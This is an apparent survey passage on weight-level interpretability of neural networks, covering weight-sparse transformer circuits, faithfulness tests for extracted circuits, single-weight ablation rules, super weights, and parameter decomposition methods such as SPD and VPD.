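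In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) show how much weights alone can reveal if the results are checked. They treat a virtual weight as meaningful only if it is far larger than the other weights to or from the same feature. They use these outliers to guess which tokens activate the feature, then run the model on each token and keep only the correct guesses. This produced descriptions for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. The descriptions were about as good as those from methods that search large text collections for whatever activates a feature. In Gemma and Llama, the method worked least often in the middle layers, where many features depend on context and no single token reliably activates them.

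## Testing what individual weights do

Ablating a weight, or removing it, is the obvious way to find out what it does. But in an ordinary trained network, many computations share each weight, so removing one may slightly disturb several of them. Some researchers therefore first train the network to work with far fewer weights.

### Training with nearly all weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be exactly zero, which makes the networks *weight-sparse*. Training starts with an ordinary, or *dense*, network. After every step, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps fewer weights as the first half of training proceeds, ending with about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.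 A weight set to zero can return if a later step makes it large enough to be kept.

This discourages spreading a feature out. A unit needs ten weights to read all of a feature that occupies ten entries of the residual stream, but only one weight if the feature has an entry to itself.

To compare sparse and dense networks, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether a string of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it. They gave every *node* a switch, where a node is a unit, a channel inside an attention head, or an entry that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Switching a node off fixes it at its average value over the training text, which is called *mean ablation*. They then used gradient descent to adjust the switches, but not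 the weights, to lower the task's loss plus a penalty for each node left on. The usual target was a loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

At any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many nonzero weights between their remaining nodes as those in a dense model that predicted ordinary code about equally well. In the reverse experiment, the researchers switched off only the circuit, and the network then did the tasks badly.

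The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 weights. One unit in the first layer is active at an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where it determines which mark comes next. Each of the nine weights has an understandable role in this task. But the two units and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and explaining this circuit does not explain what the other 32 do.

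Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the network close a nested list with too few brackets. When the researchers tested the full network on long lists, it made the predicted mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, partly because current chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Removing more weights from a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but the researchers have not been able to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They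 do not expect to train a leading model this way. As a partial substitute, they trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps to translate between the two. Changing a "quote type" entry in the sparse model and translating the change made the dense model switch quotation marks. They describe these results as preliminary.

### Readable circuits that the network may not use

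Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, which looked understandable. But some of these circuits were *unfaithful*, meaning that they did the task in a way the full network did not.

The most striking test used a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when leo went to the woods", the correct next word was "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. The network had no reason to have learned this, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. A circuit for the sensible version, choosing "he" or "she", was only a little easier to find and took around 10 nodes.

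Circuits for sensible tasks also had problems. In the full network, the attention head that handles pronouns attended to the earlier name. In the circuit, the same head attended equally to every word, and it worked only because the search kept channels that were active on names and nearly inactive elsewhere. Another node distinguished questions from statements in the circuit, but in the full network its activity at the end of a sentence did not depend on whether the sentence was a question.

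Drori also tested the circuits on slightly different text. In prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first name. All the prompts in the search paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name's gender. The full network was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it does not rely on this shortcut. Of 100 searches from different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits used the shortcut and failed almost completely on same-gender prompts.

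A commenter on the post suggested how a search can produce behaviour that the network lacks. Suppose four nodes add 2, −2, 1 and −1 to the score of the word "when". In the full network they cancel. A search that may switch off any node can keep only the first, which gives "when" a score of 2. The commenter proposed adding a second, adversarial search that switches some of the discarded nodes back on, whichever do the most damage. Here it would restore the −2 and the −1, and the score would fall to −1. The second search has to choose one set of nodes for a whole batch of texts, because otherwise it could exploit noise and break faithful circuits too.

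Normalisation makes the problem worse. Switching off most nodes shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation then scales up whatever is left, so a node that contributed little to the original prediction can dominate the new one. When Drori held the normalisation at the full network's values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in a smaller one.

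It is unclear how far the objection applies to the original circuits. Drori set the discarded nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than mean ablation, but concedes that mean ablation might have given more faithful ones, though it would have taken about 100 nodes for choosing a pronoun. Another commenter was surprised, having generally found that mean ablation gave the smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is a weak test. A stricter one replaces each discarded node's activity with values it takes on other texts, and in their early experiments this was much harder to pass. Their best evidence is the full network's mistake on long lists, which they predicted from the circuit before finding it.

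Drori concludes that the search is flawed and says the results have little bearing on sparse training itself. A single weight's role in an extracted circuit is therefore a hypothesis about its role in the network, and it has to be tested in the network.

### Finding a rule for when a weight matters

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, remove one weight at a time and leave the rest of the network intact. They ask on which inputs the weight makes a difference, out of everything the network was trained to handle, rather than choosing a task in advance.

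They run the network on a body of text twice, once normally and once with the weight set to zero, and compare the predicted probabilities at every token. They collect the positions that account for 90% of the total difference and show them to a language model, with eight tokens of context on either side. The language model describes what these positions have in common by writing a short Python function that returns true or false at each token. It makes 100 attempts, and the program scores each one.

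To score a rule, the program removes the weight everywhere and puts it back only where the rule is true. If the rule is right, this should restore nearly all of the network's performance. The program then does the opposite, putting the weight back only where the rule is false, which should restore almost nothing. With ΔL again standing for the rise in loss when the weight is missing everywhere, the two measures are:

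recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight only where the rule is true − normal loss) / ΔL

inverse = 1 − (loss with the weight only where the rule is false − normal loss) / ΔL

Suppose the normal loss is 2.3400 nats and removing the weight raises it to 2.3410, so ΔL is 0.0010. Restoring the weight only where the rule is true lowers the loss to 2.3401, which undoes 0.9 of ΔL. This fraction is the recovery. Restoring it only where the rule is false lowers the loss to 2.3409, which undoes 0.1 of ΔL. This fraction is the inverse. The rule's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, which here is 0.9. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75.

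A rule that is always true describes nothing, yet it gets a perfect score, with a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore also reject any rule that is true at more than half of the tokens. This *coverage cap* is the main safeguard against vague rules, since the inverse adds little information. In nearly all the examples they publish, recovery and inverse add up to about 1. A rule that picks tokens at random recovers about as much of the effect as the share of tokens it covers, so under the cap it can score no more than about 0.5 by chance. The cap is still generous, since a rule that covers half the text passes if it captures three quarters of the effect.

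One weight in Gao and colleagues' model gives a clear result. Its rule is true when the current token is "import" or "from", which Python programs use to load other code. Removing the weight raises the loss by 0.00042 nats, and the rule has a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%.

### How many weights pass

A rule might fit only the text it was written for. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim split each body of text into 12 slices, used the first to write and choose the rule, tested it on another, and then scored it on the remaining ten. For the *robust* rate, a weight counts only if its average score on those ten slices passes the threshold and is reliably higher than an uninterpretable weight would get. All the slices came from the same kind of source, so the rules might still fail on unusual inputs.

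They applied the test to two sparse and two dense models. Drori's pair has the same architecture with and without sparse training, and Pythia-70m is a small dense language model trained on general text. The figures are percentages of the nonzero weights they sampled from the layers' blocks of units:

| Model | Same text | One new slice | Robust, ten new slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
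| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% of a sparse model's weights, which matches none of these columns, and the paper does not explain where that figure comes from. An earlier conference abstract of the same work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, which are the results for one new slice. The robust rates, roughly 10 to 15%, are the safest to quote because they depend least on a lucky choice of text.

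Drori's pair of models gives the fairest comparison, since the other two models differ in training text as well as sparsity. In Drori's pair, sparse training raised the robust rate from 1.5% to 9.6%. Scores were also steadier in the sparse models, where 85 to 90% of the variation reflected lasting differences between weights. In Pythia, that share was 47%, and much of the variation came from the choice of text.

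Weights with larger effects pass the test more often. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal changed the loss by at least 0.0001 nats were robustly interpretable. Dense models have few such weights, and the sample from Pythia contained none. A low pass rate in a dense model is therefore somewhat ambiguous, because the weights may have effects too small for the test to detect rather than mixed effects. However, sparse models did better at every effect size, so smaller effects do not fully explain the lower rate in dense models.

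The rates also depend on which language model writes the rules. They differed by up to about 30 percentage points across four language models, and stronger models gave higher rates, but the four networks ranked in the same order with each. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that most parameters of a sparse model have an explanation if one includes the zeros, which do nothing. This is true, but if 99% of the weights are zero and 15% of the rest pass, the zeros account for 99 of the 99.15% of weights that have an explanation.

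### Nine weights into one unit

The paper examines a unit in Gao and colleagues' model that is active mainly on numbers. Someone who studied only its activity would label it a digit detector. The procedure gives each of the unit's nine nonzero input weights its own description. Some weights matter for one-digit numbers, others for two- or three-digit numbers, and others for digits in general or for something else.

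A simplified version shows how one label can cover several weights. Suppose one input weight multiplies an entry of the residual stream that is active only for three-digit numbers, and another multiplies an entry that is active only for single digits. Removing the first weight silences the unit at "200" but leaves it unchanged at "7", and removing the second does the reverse. Because the unit sums these contributions, you cannot tell from its activity alone that different weights produce it on different inputs. Some of the nine descriptions are less reliable than others. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim flag any weight whose removal changes the loss by less than 0.00001 nats, because noise can then produce a high score.

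In Drori's sparse model, a unit that seems to detect verbs of speaking has 86 nonzero input weights. The researchers described the 20 with the strongest effects. Six raise the unit's activity at words such as "said" and "whispered", and three lower it at verbs of thinking such as "believed". Another lowers it at "would" and "could", seven respond to punctuation, and three respond to particular words or phrases. Not all of these descriptions pass the test. The rule for "would" and "could" has a recovery of only 0.27, and the researchers put it in its group partly because it resembles its neighbours.

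A weight can also fail the test because the rules are too limited to describe its role. One weight in the circuit for quotation marks stops the network from closing a string too early, and whether a string is still open depends on earlier tokens. When the language model could refer only to the current token, its best rule scored −0.98. When it could look back up to eight tokens, it found a rule that scored 0.83. A weight whose role depends on the meaning of a sentence, or on something 50 tokens earlier, would still fail. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore regard their rates as a lower bound on what the method could find.

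### When a weight matters and what it does

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that the test identifies when a weight matters, "not what it computes once active". For example, a weight that makes a module's name more likely after "import" could have the same rule and the same score as one that makes a closing bracket less likely at the same place. If a weight's role includes both what it contributes and the inputs on which it contributes, the test addresses only the inputs.

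A rule that passes also does not quite establish that the weight has one role. Many of the rules are lists of tokens, such as one that checks whether the current token is "th", "ode" or "b". For the weight that helps with both dates and street addresses, the rule "the token is part of a date or a street address" is short and readable and could pass easily, but it describes two jobs joined by "or".

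A rule can also pass while leaving out part of a weight's effect. One of the speech-verb unit's inputs has a rule for the word "as", with a recovery of 1.22 and an inverse of −0.22. If these figures are not noise, restoring the weight only at "as" makes the network slightly better than normal, and restoring it everywhere else makes the network slightly worse than having no weight. In that case, the weight helps at "as" and does some harm elsewhere, with the total harm about a fifth of the help. The rule describes only the help, but its score is still far above the threshold.

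### Effects that redundancy hides

Removing one weight at a time can understate a weight's effect when another weight does the same job. Suppose a network chooses between two quotation marks, and two separate weights each add 3 to the score of the correct one, while the other mark scores 0. The correct mark then has a probability of 99.8%. Without one of the weights, its score is 3 and its probability is still 95.3%, so the loss rises by only 0.046 nats. Without both, the probability falls to 50% and the loss rises by 0.69 nats. Each weight tested alone appears to have about 7% of the effect that the two have together.

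With more backups, the effect of each single weight would shrink further, until it disappeared in the noise. Small effects are therefore hard to interpret. For the speech-verb unit, 66 of the 86 input weights had effects too small to analyse. Some of these weights may be useless, and others may do the same work as a weight elsewhere in the network. Testing weights in pairs would distinguish some of these cases, but a network with 20,000 nonzero weights has about 200 million pairs.

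Redundancy can also make a component look more distinctive than it is. In the circuit that counts nested lists, attention layers 2 and 3 both write to the same entry of the residual stream, and their contributions rise and fall together. When Gao and colleagues set layer 3's contribution to zero, the loss on ordinary code rose by 0.004 nats. When they instead replaced it with a scaled copy of layer 2's contribution, the loss rose by only 0.0007 nats, so most of the damage came from weakening the shared signal. They therefore removed layer 3 from their account of the circuit and scaled up layer 2 to compensate, but warned that applying this adjustment freely could hide superposition.

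### A weight that a whole model depends on

At the other extreme, removing a single number can ruin a large dense model. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found individual weights whose removal multiplied a model's *perplexity* by about 1,000 and reduced its accuracy on multiple-choice tests to the level of guessing. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses among. A thousandfold rise in perplexity raises the loss by 6.9 nats, about 16,000 times the effect of the weight for "import" and "from". *Language Models Are Getting Harder to Kill* (Wesel, 2025) gives an example from Llama-7B, which completes "my favorite condiment is" with "mustard" when intact and with a string of stray symbols when its super weight is set to zero.

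*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the collapse in five models, using the locations that Yu and colleagues had reported. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a four-option multiple-choice test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so a model that can no longer write may still pick many correct answers.

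Five other models had no reported super weight locations, so the researchers removed the largest weights instead, with no measurable effect. They conclude that the super weight phenomenon does not apply to all language models. The experiment shows that a weight's size is not enough to identify a super weight, but those models might have super weights that are not among their largest weights.

The local effect of a super weight is fairly well understood. The weight sits in the matrix that writes a block's results back to the residual stream, and it produces an extremely large value there. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 text samples through OLMo-1B and recorded which weights produced the largest spikes. Nine weights did so in every sample, so the spikes do not depend on a particular subject or word. Earlier researchers had found that such outliers stay nearly constant whatever the input.

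One could say the weight has a single role, which is to supply a large, steady value. But the later layers that depend on this value do many different things, and all of them can fail when it disappears. The collapse is therefore compatible with the weight having one role in the residual stream and thousands in the model's behaviour, and the size of the collapse doesn't show how any of the affected functions works.

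Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test would probably not find a rule for a super weight. If removing the weight spoils the predictions nearly everywhere, the correct rule is "always", which exceeds the coverage cap. The weight for "import" and "from" can be described precisely even though its effect is tiny. A super weight may have no such description despite its enormous effect, so importance and specificity have to be measured separately.

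A super weight can also be replaced. *Superweight Surgery* deleted the one in OLMo-1B and then trained a small correction to one row of a weight matrix, which restored about 93% of the lost performance. The correction spread the missing weight's job over other weights rather than simply recreating it. The original network needed that weight because of how its other weights had developed around it, but a slightly different network can work without it.

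Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether important weights are good ones to train. They trained only the largest weights in OLMo-1B, from 100 to 8,192 of them. Accuracy on the four-option test fell from 61% to about 25%, which is chance. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of matrix instead raised it to 64%. Because they selected the weights by size, most of the 8,192 were probably not super weights in the original sense. Still, the network evidently works only if its other weights suit the new values of the large ones.

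## Mechanisms made of parts of many weights

If a weight serves several computations, ablating it disturbs all of them. Parameter decomposition avoids this by splitting each weight's value into parts that belong to different mechanisms and sum to the stored value. Each mechanism is made of parts of many weights.

One can write all of a network's parameters as one long list, which is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. A mechanism is then a direction in this space, a list of the same length that gives its share of every parameter. The lists for all the mechanisms add up to the trained network's parameters.

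Four weights are enough for an example. Suppose a date sets two sending units to (1, 1) and a street address sets them to (1, −1). One mechanism responds to dates by setting two receiving units to (0.3, 0.1), and another responds to addresses by setting them to (0.1, 0.3). The weights are:

| Weight | From the date mechanism | From the address mechanism | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sender to first receiver | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
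| Second sender to first receiver | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.1 |
| First sender to second receiver | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| Second sender to second receiver | 0.05 | −0.15 | −0.1 |

Each mechanism here is a *rank-one* matrix, the simplest kind. It computes one weighted sum of the inputs, using its read direction, and adds that much of one fixed pattern, its write direction, to the outputs. Its contribution to a weight is its write value at the receiving unit times its read value at the sending unit, so a stored weight is a sum of products:

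weight = write₁ × read₁ + write₂ × read₂ + …

The date mechanism has a read direction of (0.5, 0.5) and a write direction of (0.3, 0.1), so it contributes 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 to the first weight. The address mechanism has a read direction of (0.5, −0.5). For a date, the weighted sum is 1 in the date mechanism and 0 in the address mechanism. For an address, it is 0 in the date mechanism and 1 in the address mechanism.

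The file lists 0.2 twice but doesn't show that the first is mostly for dates and the second mostly for addresses. Ablating either weight changes the output for both kinds of text. But subtracting the date mechanism from all four weights removes the response to dates and leaves the response to addresses unchanged.

A researcher starts with only the last column, and many pairs of rank-one matrices add up to the same four numbers. For example, one matrix could hold both weights from the first sender and the other both weights from the second. But then every date and every address would need both matrices, whereas in the table each needs only one. Parameter decomposition mostly relies on this difference, looking for the split in which each input needs as few pieces as possible.

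### From attributions to random ablation

The first method of this kind was attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), from 2025. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) explains how APD worked and why the three researchers replaced it. APD used gradients to estimate which components mattered for an input, then ran the network again with only the top few. It trained the components to reproduce the original output, to add up to the original parameters and to be simple. But each component took as much memory as the whole network, and researchers had to guess in advance how many components an input would need. Gradients are also often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component.

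Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one *subcomponents*. There can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for computations in superposition. SPD also replaces gradients with ablation. For each input, small auxiliary networks predict every subcomponent's *causal importance*, g, which is 1 if the network needs the subcomponent and 0 if one can remove it without changing the output. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

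mask = g + (1 − g) × r

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1, and the subcomponent stays. If g is 0, the mask can be anything from 0 to 1, so the subcomponent may vanish, shrink or stay. Training penalises high values of g but also requires the masked network to give the original output. A subcomponent's importance g should therefore stay high only where removing the subcomponent would change the output.

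### Ablations chosen to break the explanation

Random masks rarely include the most damaging combinations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that when they trained with random masks alone, a deliberate search could still find masks that made the predictions worse than random masks did. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), builds this search into training. Gradient ascent adjusts the values of r to make the output as wrong as possible, and training then adjusts the subcomponents in response. The search can weaken only subcomponents with an importance below 1.

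VPD has four aims:

- The subcomponents add up to the original weights. A remainder matrix holds whatever they miss, and training keeps it small.
- Each input needs as few subcomponents as possible.
- The output stays the same whichever combination of unimportant subcomponents one removes, wholly or partly.
- Each subcomponent is as simple as possible.

The third aim is much stricter than requiring that one can remove all the unimportant subcomponents together. If the effects of two subcomponents cancel each other out, both count as important under this aim. The commenter on Drori's circuits proposed an adversarial search to find the same kind of cancellation.

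Bushnaq and colleagues also use an absurd decomposition to show why this aim is necessary. For every text in the training data, one could invent a component that produces the right output for that text and label it important only for that text. One more component could make them all sum to the network's real weights. This lookup table would have no relation to how the network works. It would still reproduce every output as long as all the other components stayed off, but switching some of them back on would ruin the output.

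The fourth aim needs more than rank-one matrices. If the date and address mechanisms had the same write direction, their sum would also be rank-one, and a single subcomponent could do both jobs. VPD discourages this with a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens at which a subcomponent is important. For a subcomponent that is fully important at n tokens and unimportant elsewhere, the penalty is proportional to:

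n × log₂(1 + n)

One subcomponent that is important at four dates and four addresses has a penalty of 8 × log₂9, or about 25. Two subcomponents that are important at four tokens each have a combined penalty of about 19, so splitting lowers the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues say they are not confident that this is the best measure of simplicity.

The published dimensions of the network that predicts importance imply roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the language model it helps to explain. It also processes the whole text, including later tokens. A network this powerful could make a poor decomposition look good by selecting whichever subcomponents happen to give the right answer for each text. The adversarial search is the main protection against this.

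### A small language model in 10,000 pieces

The language model has four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 of its matrices, which contain about 28 million of those parameters. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 remained in use after training. On average, 205 of these (2.1%) had an importance above zero at each token.

The subcomponents give a shorter description of the network at each token, where 205 of them take only about 1 to 3% as many numbers as the network's 28 million weights. They do not clearly give a shorter description of the whole network. Each subcomponent takes 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so all 9,972 take between 15 and 38 million.

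The number of subcomponents in use hardly depended on the number allowed. When the researchers allowed from half to four times the original number, between 6,500 and 7,000 were in use each time, by a slightly different count. Transcoders, by contrast, used more features whenever they were allowed more.

Many subcomponents are active in recognisable contexts. In the second layer's attention, one is active on "it" and another on forms of "to be". Most attention subcomponents have weights in several heads, but this alone is only weak evidence that a computation spans those heads. A pair of subcomponents, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, provides better evidence. Their combined effect on the attention score is strongest for nearby tokens. One head in this layer appears to specialise in attending to the previous token, and removing the pair's contribution greatly reduced attention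 to recent tokens both in that head and in the other heads that had been attending to them. Studying that head alone would have shown only part of the mechanism.

The researchers also looked for the subcomponents behind particular predictions. *Paper Summary*, by Goodfire, the company behind the work, describes how the model predicts "her" after "the princess lost". One path carries information from "princess" through attention, and another detects the verb "lost" and makes pronouns such as "her" more likely.

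In a second case, the effect of removing subcomponents from a circuit depended on the masks. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed a group of attention subcomponents from the full model, this fell to 0.015. When they removed the same group from the circuit they had extracted, the probability stayed at about 1 with the importance values as masks, but fell to 0.021 with adversarial masks, much closer to the result in the full model.

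One can edit a mechanism by keeping its read direction and replacing its write direction. If the date mechanism in the table writes (0, 0.4) instead of (0.3, 0.1), all four stored weights change, to 0.05, −0.05, 0.35 and 0.05, but the response to an address is still (0.1, 0.3).

Bushnaq and colleagues edited a subcomponent that is active on the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write direction with one that raises the score of "o", so the model completed emoticons as surprised faces. They compared the edit with fine-tuning, which trained a small correction to the same matrix. With ten examples, fine-tuning changed the surrounding text less than the hand edit did, but it had larger side effects on text in general. With 947 examples, fine-tuning was better than the hand edit on both measures. The researchers call their example cherry-picked, because the model seemed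 to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The edit shows that changing a subcomponent can be a usable way to control a behaviour, but it doesn't show that most behaviours can be controlled this way.

### How well the subcomponents reproduce the model

The subcomponents reproduce the original weights almost perfectly when all of them are present, but less well when the unimportant ones are missing. "Pretraining compute recovered" is the share of the original training run after which the model had reached the same loss:

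| Subcomponents used | Loss (nats) | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column is a harsh measure because models improve slowly late in training, so raising the loss by just 0.01 nats is equivalent to losing 18% of the run. But the gap is still substantial, because a rise from 2.71 to 2.94 typically lowers the probability of the correct token by about a fifth. The subcomponents labelled unimportant therefore contribute a fair amount, together, to the model's predictions.

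Transcoders can do better than this under the conditions they were trained for, but they are more fragile. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained some transcoders on the original model's activity and then made each one work with the imperfect output of those before it, the loss rose by about 3 nats. With VPD, the loss rose by between 0.32 and 0.42 nats under every arrangement they tried. Since a masked set of subcomponents still runs through the original network's architecture, this stability is some evidence that VPD finds pieces of the model's computation rather than a substitute for it.

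The adversarial results are worse. The researchers measured the change in output as a KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions agree. The divergence was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8 nats, so the predictions after 160 and 320 steps were far worse than uniform guessing. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* concludes that the decomposition only partly meets the requirement that one can remove unimportant pieces in any combination.

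Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness would be too strict a requirement. In superposition, inactive computations add a little noise, which normally averages out. If 50 of them each add 0.01 to a score and another 50 each subtract 0.01, they cancel. A search that removes only the negative ones then raises the score by 0.5, although no researcher would call any of the 100 important.

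The reply is sound in principle, but it probably does not excuse all of the failure. The researchers made the search use the same masks for all 128 texts in a batch, to stop it from exploiting noise in single texts, and the long searches still broke the model. They accept that the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and suspect that a much more robust one is possible. They suggest judging robustness by the ablations people would realistically make. That standard is reasonable for editing a model, but a claim that certain subcomponents play no part in a prediction needs a stricter test.

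### Why the split is not unique

Many different splits add up to the right matrix, so the result depends on what else a method optimizes for. In the table of dates and addresses, the two mechanisms have eight nonzero read and write values in total. Separating the weights by sending unit takes only six, because each matrix then has a single nonzero read value. Minimizing the number of pieces used per input favors the first split, while maximizing the number of zeros favors the second. Sparse weight decomposition, a 2026 variant, uses the second kind of criterion and writes each weight matrix as the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros.

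The mechanisms also depend on the data. If texts set the sending units to (1, 0) or (0, 1) instead of (1, 1) or (1, −1), separating the weights by sending unit would also give one piece per input, so the same four weights would have different mechanisms.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, show how strongly the choice of text affects a real decomposition. Their method splits only the mechanisms that the model uses on a chosen set of texts and leaves everything else in one catch-all matrix. For the two Python phrases "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", it found 77 subcomponents in the model that Bushnaq and colleagues had studied. In the full decomposition, the model uses at least 1,708 subcomponents on the same phrases. One reason for the difference is that the targeted method can merge subcomponents that are always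 active together in the chosen texts.

The method also needs ordinary text during training. Without it, the subcomponents still reproduced the model's answers to the two phrases, but removing any of them badly disturbed the model's predictions on other text. Correct output on the texts of interest therefore doesn't guarantee that the split is correct.

Two runs of VPD with the same aims and data give different subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent from one run with its closest counterpart in another and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, compared with 0.13 before training. The average for whole subcomponents was 0.28. Transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce the output of each layer, reached 0.81.

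Some of this disagreement is harmless. For example, a mechanism that passes two numbers on unchanged needs two rank-one pieces, but these can read the numbers along any two different directions. Vigouroux and Sharkey call the individual subcomponents "meaningless" in such cases, because only their sum has to match the mechanism. Disagreement is more worrying if it arises because training stopped too early, or because the query and key subcomponents drifted together to directions that the original network does not use, much as one can rotate the stored query and key matrices without changing the attention scores.

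Bushnaq and colleagues answer that there may be no single correct decomposition. They suggest that a network could have "an entire space of optimal parameter components", all faithful to its computation, and they consider faithfulness more important than agreement between runs. This position is coherent, but it weakens the claim that the subcomponents are *the* mechanisms. If one run splits a weight of 0.2 into 0.15 and 0.05 and an equally good run splits it into 0.1 and 0.1, neither split is a fact about the weight.

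Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, try to narrow the choice using the network's activity. Each of their subcomponents switches on and off together with a feature that helps reconstruct this activity, and the active subcomponents must reproduce the matrix's output. They drop two of VPD's requirements, that the subcomponents add up to the stored weights and that they withstand ablation in any combination. The contributions to a weight of 0.2 therefore need not total 0.2, for instance if part of the weight multiplies signals that never occur.

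They compared the methods on one matrix from each of three models. A language model saw four texts on which a subcomponent was active and one on which another was active, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing gives a score of 0.20:

| Model | VPD | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 | 0.57 |

Deleting selected subcomponents from the Qwen matrix to change one feature had an effect 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as deleting random ones did. With VPD the ratio was 0.9, no better than chance.

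The comparison may be somewhat unfair to VPD. Cao and colleagues used the same penalty strengths for it in all three models, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the penalty on importance usually needs tuning for each new model. But adjusting this penalty automatically did not change the conclusion. Cao and colleagues also judge earlier methods, including sparse weight decomposition, hard to interpret. But pieces that are easy to interpret are not necessarily the ones the network uses, and a method that does not test combinations of ablations does less to rule out pieces that merely correlate with the network's behaviour.

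### Tests against known mechanisms

Small networks built for simple tasks offer a clearer test, because researchers know roughly which mechanisms to expect. Bushnaq and colleagues reported in 2025 that SPD recovered the known mechanisms in every toy network they tried, including two that APD could not handle in practice. In one of these, five features pass through two units. The matrix into those units could be written as the sum of two rank-one pieces, but SPD finds five, one for each feature. SPD can therefore separate computations in superposition, as the theory requires.

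This is good evidence that the optimisation works, but weaker evidence that its aims are right for a language model. The toy tasks have independent features that seldom occur together, so the correct split of the network is nearly the same as the one with the fewest pieces per input, but language may not divide into such separate features.

Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy network for which the decomposition with the fewest subcomponents is wrong. They trained it to copy a number while often removing one of its two attention layers, so each layer learned to do the copying without the other. The decomposition missed many of the subcomponents involved, because the penalty on importance is lower when a backup is left out. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in a language model. Redundancy, which makes single weights look unimportant under ablation, is therefore also a problem for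 methods that decompose the weights.

The most convincing result in a language model is an edit that the training objective did not include. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed a 12-layer model on the same two Python phrases, which it normally completes with "np" and "pd". They chose two pairs of subcomponents and swapped the write directions within each pair. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Its predictions on most other text barely changed, even where it predicted "np" or "pd" for other reasons. They tried only these two pairs, and the phrases are short and memorised, so the task was easy. But a lookup table of outputs would have given no reason to expect the swap to work.

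They also extracted everything the four-layer model needs for CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. This took 1,638 subcomponents and about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. With only these subcomponents, the model still predicted CSS fairly well but failed on every other language they tried.

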